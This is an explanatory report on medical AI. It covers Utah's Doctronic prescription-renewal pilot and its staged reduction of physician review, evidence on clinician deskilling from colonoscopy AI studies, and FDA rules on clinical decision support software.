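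In return, the Division promises not to treat the renewals as unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the contract. It also promises not to discipline a physician solely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every renewal carries a licensed physician's name. Once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance, the physician named as accountable may never have seen the request.

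Some of the contract's limits are more reliable than others. Ordinary software can block any drug that isn't on the list, regardless of the AI's assessment of the patient. But the AI must also pass clinically complex cases to a doctor, and that limit works only if the AI identifies them as complex.

### How the AI handles a request

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
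2. They upload a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient.
3. The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.
4. The AI interviews the patient. It confirms how they take the drug and why, then asks whether it is working and about side effects, symptoms, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in health and any blood tests that are due.
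5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal and sends it to the patient's pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI. In the first phase, a physician has to approve it too.

If a case falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests that the drug may be causing a problem, the AI must pass it to a physician. Patients can ask for human review at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician.

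### What a pharmacy record leaves out

Most of the interview depends on what the patient knows and remembers. A full health record could add kidney results, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis or a hospital letter stopping the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that this information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot does.

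The man with atrial fibrillation could be affected, because Doctronic's list includes apixaban, an anticoagulant used for his condition. Under the original contract, the AI would ask whether he had completed his blood tests but would not have to see the results.

The memo proposed stricter rules for apixaban and two similar drugs. The first renewal would last only 30 days. Before each renewal, the AI would ask about bleeding, planned procedures and recently started painkillers such as ibuprofen, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. A physician would recheck the patient's kidney function at about 90 days and review the case twice a year after that. Doctronic would also need current laboratory results on file before releasing the drug. These rules would make the pilot much safer for the patient, but they could still miss ibuprofen he had bought without a prescription for years, unless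 he mentioned it when the AI asked about his other medicines.

The same memo says the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with the memo's own proposals, which require blood tests for apixaban and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

The office decided not to require access to the full record, partly because a physician was already reviewing every renewal. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could have excluded many of the people the pilot was meant to help. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or take a free telehealth appointment, and note why if they declined. Physicians will stop reviewing every renewal in the pilot's second phase, so the office should reconsider the requirement then.

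### Removing the doctor in three phases

For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals directly and a physician reviews all of them afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

These numbers are large enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. By the rule of three, finding no serious errors in 250 patients would be consistent with a true rate of up to 1.2%, and finding none in 1,250 patients with a rate of up to about 0.25%. The monthly sample would be slow to find rare errors. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and two of them are dangerous. A 5% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample has a 19% chance. The contract also provides for an AI judge to review every conversation, but AI judges are poor at noticing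 what is missing.

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score. The state was stricter with a second company, Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Legion's AI must also stop and call in a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania.

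Utah later tightened Doctronic's first phase. The pilot was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own, and the office must approve the move. Doctronic's list has at least nine classes of drug, so if the groups match those classes, moving them all to the second phase would take at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. This is a much better way to keep the AI within scope, because 250 renewals of mostly blood pressure tablets would be weak evidence that it handles anticoagulants safely.

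### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published data on the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for example when the patient needed new laboratory tests (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*; TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*).

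The first physician to review the AI's recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a test result, and a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians considered renewal appropriate. In every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
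|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 4 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 2 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician thought the AI was too cautious | 9 |

The 91% is the more useful figure. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had reviewed every recommended renewal and also questioned 9%, they would have questioned another 6% that the first had approved, since both questioned 3%. Both physicians would then have approved only about 85% of the renewals.

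On the same assumption, the two physicians would have agreed with each other in about 88% of cases. That fits the claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. But it would mean the physicians disagreed on about one renewal in eight, so matching their level of agreement is not a demanding test. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the first pass mark in Legion's contract, although the two companies may count agreement differently.

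The six or so renewals that the first physician questioned matter most for safety, because in the second phase all 72 would go straight to the pharmacy before a physician could question any of them.

Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. Those physicians knew what the AI had recommended, which could have influenced them, since physicians in the Lahore trial did much worse when an AI's advice contained errors. They also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed a problem it never asked about. The state has started an independent review, which would be most informative if the physicians conducting it interviewed some of the patients themselves.

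In roughly the first three months, neither Doctronic nor the public reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. When physicians disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

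Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found some of the AI's referrals too cautious. If tuning removed only those referrals, the AI would approve about 81 requests in 100 instead of 72. But tuning might also stop the AI from referring some of the 19 that physicians agreed needed a doctor. A less cautious AI would need new evidence, because the first five months tested a different version. The state said it was in no hurry to make the AI less cautious.

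### Is a renewal a clinical decision?

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new interactions, adjust the dose if necessary and make sure the drug still works. Without that assessment, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

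The board's argument is strongest for conditions that patients can't feel. A man whose kidneys are slowly getting worse may tell the AI that he feels well and has no side effects. Renewing his current dose can then be a mistake, even though the AI isn't allowed to change it. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board in June to express its own concern and urge the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

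The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It held that patients were already getting the normal standard of care because physicians were still approving every renewal. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. It could also change or cancel the pilot at any time if the AI missed its safety benchmarks.

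The May memo added the stronger argument that ordinary renewals often fall well short of the board's description. Covering clinicians work through queues of refill requests with little review of each patient. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for people they have never met. Patients who run out of medicine can be seriously harmed, and the memo cites an estimate linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their drugs as prescribed. An AI that asks every patient about side effects and interactions might be more thorough than a tired doctor with 50 requests to clear.

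The board is right that a renewal is a clinical decision, even when a doctor makes it in a hurry, but that doesn't show that an AI would make the decision worse than doctors currently do. The state's reply is convincing about the first phase but covers much less of what happens once physicians stop approving renewals in advance, when the board's objection really applies. By the memo's own account, its comparisons are imperfect, because a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and an emergency doctor can examine them, whereas the AI has only a text conversation.

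The best way to settle the dispute would be to compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renew in the usual way. Researchers could count how many in each group ran out of medicine, had a serious side effect or were still on the wrong dose a year later. The pilot tracks adherence and safety, but the office has scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Prior review by doctors could therefore end before anyone knows whether patients are better off.

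Relations between the office and the board have improved since April. They now have a joint working group, and new proposals go to the board's own AI group for comment. The state has also removed flecainide (for abnormal heart rhythms) and butalbital (for headaches) from Doctronic's list. But in July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the refill programme was a doctor.

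### Where the pilot stands in late 2026

The AI was still not acting alone in the latest detailed reports. Perrone wrote in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in its first phase seven months after it began. Fierce Healthcare also describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the contract requires physicians to review every case. The state should clarify which applies before that phase begins, because a 10% check would leave about 900 of the 1,000 patients without physician review.

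The pilot's original 12 months ended in October 2026. According to the state's published answers, the office decides whether to continue the pilot and continuation is not automatic, so its future is uncertain. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots on October 9. No results appear to have been published from renewals that the AI issued without a doctor's prior approval.

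Utah has meanwhile allowed other companies to do more. In October it announced three further pilots. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) says they could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise and care plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy. Neither pilot had started by early October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

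The third company, Nolla Health, can issue first prescriptions for acne. Its AI chooses among doctor-approved treatments based on photographs of the patient's face and answers to a fixed set of questions. It can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and only to adults whose acne is not severe.

| | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Start acne treatment |
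| Doctor reviews every case before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
| Doctor reviews a sample | Monthly, 5–10% | Monthly | Weekly |

Nolla's AI has a harder task than Doctronic's because it has to judge the condition and choose a treatment, but its first stage is less than half the size. The smaller stage is defensible because a badly chosen acne cream usually does far less harm than a badly managed anticoagulant, and the harm is easier to reverse. Nolla also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, though the agreement rate doesn't measure how often both were wrong.

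TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy, has warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes major changes to an AI tool after adoption without the scrutiny the original received. Doctronic already hopes to add drugs to its list, including injectables for diabetes. Requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions for each drug group would guard against scope creep if the state treated injectables as a new group and started them in the first phase.

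About 40 new proposals were awaiting evaluation, according to the state slides. Outside evaluators approved by the office will vet new applications alongside the state's clinical reviewers, which should help with the workload. These agreements can waive only state rules, so federal law on medical devices may still apply.

Arizona and Texas have also set up programmes for testing AI under relaxed rules, and Wyoming was preparing one in January. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, but Fierce Healthcare mentions no agreement there.

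## Polish colonoscopy centres: what happened to skill after AI arrived

Most checks on medical AI, including sign-off and the monthly samples planned in Utah, rely on doctors who can judge a case without the AI's help. Doctors who use AI every day could gradually lose that ability. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, where the AI only flagged possible growths in the bowel.

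### Why adenoma detection matters

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining, mostly while withdrawing the camera. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove any they find. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which an endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

Adenomas are easy to miss. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which patients had two colonoscopies in a row and the first missed about 26% of adenomas. It also cites research linking each percentage-point increase in the detection rate to a roughly 3% lower risk of cancer appearing between examinations.

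Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that the adenoma detection rate predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly an endoscopist inspects the bowel. AI could raise the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas already on the screen, without making the inspection more thorough. The rate is therefore a doubtful measure of AI-assisted colonoscopy, but still a reasonable measure of how well endoscopists work alone.

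### A fall from 28.4% to 22.4%

The Polish centres introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021 as part of a larger trial, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. The researchers left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived, to give staff time to get used to it.

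The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before the AI arrived (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age, sex and reason for examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower afterwards (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

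If the fall were real and lasting, and the 3% rule applied, patients would have about 20% more cancers between examinations. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers had expected a small effect at most and thought the result "points to a genuine change in behavior".

The fall varied widely between centres:

| Centre | Before AI | AI-off days afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
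| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The fall in detection rate also varied between endoscopists. The five women's combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall fall would have been about two percentage points instead of six.

Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, concludes that the best performers may have the most to lose from AI. Budzyń and colleagues mention another possibility, regression to the mean. A very high rate over three months is usually partly luck, so the rate over the next three months will tend to be lower. This could explain why the best centres fell furthest, but it explains the overall fall less well, because centres that had been unlucky should have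 improved.

### What the critics questioned

The centres became much busier during the study, going from 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier endoscopists may have spent less time looking. The researchers had no record of how long each endoscopist spent withdrawing the camera, so they could not check the second explanation.

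Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether patients in the second period were randomly assigned to colonoscopy without AI. The patients in that group were slightly younger than those in the first period, and more of them were men. Being younger lowers the chance of an adenoma and being male raises it. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the result, so they probably don't explain it. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, and unrecorded differences could still have affected the result.

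Another reason for caution is that endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted colonoscopies, below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived, although this difference was not statistically significant. If the patients had been similar, a helpful AI should have raised the rate. Either the endoscopists had become so much less attentive that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the second group of patients had fewer adenomas.

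Two other measures did not fall significantly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers this hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill, but the objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, which is in line with the main result and narrowly missed significance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but the uncertainty was wide enough to be compatible with a fall of nearly half. Endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after, too few to show anything either way.

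In published letters, respondents mostly accepted the fall and debated what it meant. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that endoscopists with AI may pay less attention to spotting polyps and more to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They considered this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that the study may have understated the problem because it didn't count sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that this was possible, described their study as a source of hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

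The study's biggest weakness is that it had no comparison centres without AI, and detection rates can change for reasons other than AI. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which detection rates fell slightly at sites that did not use AI.

A stronger study would randomly assign endoscopists, or whole centres, to work with or without AI for several months. Both groups would then work without it, and researchers would compare their detection rates, withdrawal times and the size of the adenomas they found. Randomly assigning patients, as the larger Polish trial did, can't show how AI affects endoscopists' unaided skill because the same endoscopists treat both groups of patients.

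### Norway and Japan: no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a replication. It covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The researchers counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that correlates with the adenoma detection rate and doesn't depend on laboratory results.

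| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced group's odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI than before it, but this difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 is below that range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely among these six endoscopists.

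Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish result could therefore reflect a temporary habit of looking less carefully, which ends once endoscopists stop using AI. Another experiment, which both teams cite, found that endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. The AI also did not raise the experienced Norwegians' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much.

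In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Kudo, Ide and colleagues studied an arrangement closer to the Polish one. A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, and its endoscopists worked both with and without it. Detection without AI did not decline. However, the endoscopists may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could have hidden a modest loss of skill.

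More troublingly, Henry and East noticed that endoscopists in the Japanese data found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, which could mean that the AI distracted them with trivial growths. The *Reply to Henry and East* argues that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the researchers had not measured. That is plausible, but the study can't rule out distraction.

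The Norwegian and Japanese results are evidence against a large, permanent loss of skill among experienced endoscopists. But even a temporary loss would harm patients who had their colonoscopy while the AI was off or broken.

### Trainees who may never learn

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the terms deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling, the last of which means adopting the tool's mistakes. Deskilling is probably the easiest of the three to notice and repair. As *AI as Teammate* (2026) observes, a doctor who once did a task well can compare their work with an earlier performance and start practising again. A trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier performance to compare with and no practice to resume.

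The best evidence on trainees comes from Altal and colleagues, who combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI raised the detection rate of trainees and other less experienced endoscopists by 17% in relative terms. The trials measured performance with AI, but none tested the same endoscopists later without it. Altal and colleagues call the effect on independent skill the most important unanswered question in this research.

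One small study found that AI helped trainees learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists trained with AI and three trained without it. In each endoscopist's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The AI-trained group also seemed to spend longer withdrawing the camera, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts to look closely.

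This result is less certain than the 6,000 patients make it look, because there were only six trainees. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so a five-point gap between two groups of three could simply mean that one group was more talented.

In Norway, the less experienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards. The 36.3% in the table mostly reflects who did the colonoscopies, rather than a partial gain. Three of the seven endoscopists, all with below-average detection rates at the start, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. An analysis that adjusted for these differences gave an odds ratio of 1.03 (range 0.79 to 1.34), or almost no change.

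The evidence that AI can interfere with learning is stronger outside medicine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which secondary-school students did better at maths practice with unrestricted AI, but then did worse than a group without AI when they had to work alone. In another experiment, programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. Medical trainees have supervisors and years of practice, so the effect on them could be smaller. But unlike the five randomised trials that Altal and colleagues combined, these experiments tested how people performed without AI after they had used it.

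### Adopting the tool's mistakes

Mis-skilling would mean that a doctor learned a mistake from the AI and kept making it after the AI was gone. Following wrong AI advice is not enough, because the doctor may not learn anything from it. An endoscopist might, for example, come to treat flat growths as harmless because the AI rarely marks them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews evidence for the first step. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. In another, ten breast-screening readers looked at scans with cancers that an AI had missed. Their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

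Both experiments, like the Lahore trial, measured errors while the AI's output was on the screen. They show that doctors follow a tool's mistakes and so could learn them, but not that doctors go on to make those mistakes without the tool. To test for mis-skilling, researchers could have doctors work with an AI that makes one consistent error, then remove the AI and check whether the doctors make that error more often than before. No such study seems to exist in medicine, so mis-skilling has the weakest evidence of the three.

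### Would planning skill fade faster?

The Polish AI highlighted spots on a screen, while the endoscopist still steered the camera, searched the bowel and decided what to remove. An AI that writes care plans takes over much more of the doctor's work, and the skill involved is reasoning rather than visual search. No study has measured whether doctors get worse at planning after months of approving AI-written plans, so any answer is an inference.

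Doctors may lose skill faster when AI proposes complete plans than when it flags findings, because they stop practising the whole task. For the man with atrial fibrillation, someone has to decide which problems matter, choose an anticoagulant, work out its dose and remember the kidney test. A doctor who only approves plans may go months without doing any of this from scratch. Reviewers also need to remember what belongs in a plan to notice what is missing. The Penda officers kept practising this skill because they wrote their plans before the AI commented, and their first drafts triggered fewer red alerts over time.

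A decline in doctors' planning skill would also be harder to detect. Endoscopy centres can count adenomas, so researchers could look for a change within three months. Clinics have no comparable routine measure of how well a doctor plans without help.

Doctors may lose planning skills more slowly than visual search skills, partly because reviewing a plan is itself practice. A doctor who asks whether a dose suits a patient's kidneys is using much of the knowledge needed to choose it. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes a possible future in which doctors' core skill shifts from memorising facts to critically checking and adapting what an AI produces. Visual search also depends on steady attention from minute to minute, while doctors use the knowledge behind their plans whenever they talk to patients, teach or discuss a case.

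How quickly doctors lose skill probably depends on how carefully they review AI plans. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnostic conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it alone. If that also applies to plans, a doctor who checks one properly gets nearly as much practice as a doctor who writes one, but saves little time. Skimming saves time but gives almost no practice, and since clinics will mostly adopt AI plans to save time, faster skill loss seems more likely.

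### Practising without the AI

The most common proposal is to have doctors work regularly with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend doing this in routine work or simulation, and want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov propose AI-off sessions and formal tests of competence for trainees. Siddique suggests that experienced endoscopists may need them too.

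The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that AI-off days are enough. After AI arrived, its endoscopists still did 47% of their eligible colonoscopies without it, far more than most hospitals would schedule as practice, and detection fell in those colonoscopies. If the AI caused the fall, unaided work alone did not prevent it. Adding feedback might help, because endoscopists who see their own AI-off detection rate dropping have a reason to look harder.

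The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025) calls for basic competence in standard endoscopy and continuous monitoring of performance. Altal and colleagues raise the idea of having trainees classify a growth before they see the AI's opinion. This resembles the advice that doctors should commit to their own answer first, but trials of that advice measured the quality of the answers, not whether the doctors kept their skills.

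None of these safeguards appears to have been tested for its effect on doctors' skills. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists in ten countries, found broad support for such safeguards but did not measure anyone's performance. The best test of a safeguard comes from the school maths experiment, where a version of the AI designed as a structured tutor largely removed the harm to students' later work. This suggests that the tool's design matters, but the result may not carry over to clinics, where teaching is not the main purpose.

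A clinic that uses AI-written plans could choose one patient in ten at random and hide the AI's draft until the doctor had written a full plan. The doctor would get practice from writing the plan and feedback from comparing it with the AI's, and the clinic would have a record of whether its doctors' own plans were getting worse. Where the two plans differed, a second physician would need to judge which was better, because a doctor who had picked up the AI's mistakes would agree with it more often.

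## US and EU rules for software that recommends a treatment

The law determines whether anyone outside the company that makes a medical AI has to check it before a clinic buys it. In the United States, this depends mainly on whether the software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and often requires evidence that a device is safe and effective before a company can sell it. The FDA requires no such evidence for software that falls outside the definition.

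### Four criteria that keep software out of device regulation

Congress drew the line in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under the statute, which govinfo publishes, decision-support software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. Inputs. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. Information. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
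3. Support. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Review. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not "rely primarily" on any of them when deciding about a patient.

The polyp detectors in the Polish study would fail the inputs criterion because they analyse images. An LLM that reads a written record can meet it more easily. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), treats a single blood result as medical information, along with a report on which a clinician has noted atrial fibrillation. Software that detects atrial fibrillation from the tracing itself is a device. The AI that writes the 74-year-old man's plan could therefore stay outside device regulation if it took the diagnosis from the doctor's notes, but not if it read the tracing.

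The support criterion covers only advice to professionals, so software that advises patients remains a device. An AI that renews prescriptions without a clinician, as Utah's waiver of state rules may eventually allow, could not use this exemption either. The FDA also treats software as meeting the criterion only if it informs a clinician's judgement rather than replacing or directing it.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the review criterion by describing the tool's purpose, its intended users and patients, the information it needs, and how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and flag any missing or unexpected data.

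The FDA's recommendations can be demanding. One of its examples is a tool that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. Although the clinician has enough time to review the ranking and knows which parts of the patient's record the tool used, the tool is still a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

Even when software meets all four criteria, the government can bring it back under device rules if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely. It must first publish a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comment. It must also consider, among other things, whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the advice.

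### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The 2022 version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* treated software that gave a single, specific recommendation as a device. The FDA cited automation bias, arguing that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information than to accept one item from a list. Fulmer and Paulsen's webinar slides on the guidance, *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), list a treatment plan for a specific patient's disease or condition among the outputs that would fail the support criterion.

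A list of options passed the FDA's test, even if the software ranked them. The FDA gave the example of software that reads a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a report and offers a prioritised list of treatments.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced this guidance. Software that gives a specific output or directive still fails the support criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA now intends not to enforce the device requirements, a policy it calls "enforcement discretion".

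Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA could have reinterpreted the support criterion to include such software instead of using enforcement discretion. The result for developers is the same, but the FDA can withdraw enforcement discretion more easily, and it still considers software sold under that discretion a device.

The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29. According to its revision history, the only change was to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The policy on single recommendations stayed the same.

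| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Single specific recommendation | Fails the support criterion | Still fails, but no enforcement if it is the only appropriate option |
| Treatment plan for a specific patient | On the list of outputs that fail | List removed; one type of plan is an example of non-enforcement |
| Automation bias | A reason to regulate single recommendations | Discussed under the review criterion, with no mention of single recommendations |

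The plan in the 2026 guidance is for patients diagnosed with cognitive impairment. The software recommends treatment, including possible medication, based on the patient's diagnosis, other conditions, age, sex and preferences. A clinician should then review, revise and finalise the plan. If the software also analysed brain scans, the FDA would regulate it.

The FDA still treats some plans as directives. In another example, software uses scans to create a radiotherapy plan for a clinician to review. The software would be a device anyway because it analyses images, but the FDA adds that generating the plan amounts to "a specific treatment directive". A developer of care-plan software could find support in the same document for the view that a plan is a directive and for the view that it is not.

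### An alert, a single drug and a ten-part plan

The ibuprofen warning is the easiest case because the FDA lists drug interaction notices among the functions that are not devices, provided that clinicians can review their basis. The FDA suggests that the software link to an up-to-date source, such as the drug's label. However, it treats a sepsis alarm as a device because the alarm gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision.

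A recommendation for one anticoagulant is harder to classify. More than one drug would usually be reasonable for the man, even with his reduced kidney function. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the new policy doesn't cover a lone recommendation when other appropriate options exist. Software that suggested only apixaban would then be subject to device rules, while software that ranked three anticoagulants with apixaban first could avoid them. If the man had a mechanical heart valve, warfarin would normally be the only suitable choice, and the policy could cover a single recommendation.

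The same product could therefore need to show one option for some patients and several for others. The FDA appears to accept this, giving the example of diagnostic software that may present several possibilities, or just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

The ten-part plan has the weakest claim to an exemption:

| | Ibuprofen warning | One anticoagulant | Ten-part plan |
|---|---|---|---|
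| Support criterion, 2022 | Met | Failed | Failed |
| Support criterion, 2026 | Met | Failed, but not enforced if no other drug is appropriate | Failed, but possibly not enforced |
| Review criterion | Easy to meet with a link to the source | Achievable if the software shows its reasons and the patient's results | Hard to meet in practice |

### Can a whole plan have only one appropriate version?

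If the FDA applied its condition literally to whole plans, few would qualify. If each of the ten decisions had an independent 90% chance of having only one reasonable answer, the chance that the whole plan had only one appropriate version would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance would probably be lower for real plans, because some decisions nearly always leave room for choice. The man could reasonably return in four weeks or six, and two good doctors might choose different substitutes for ibuprofen.

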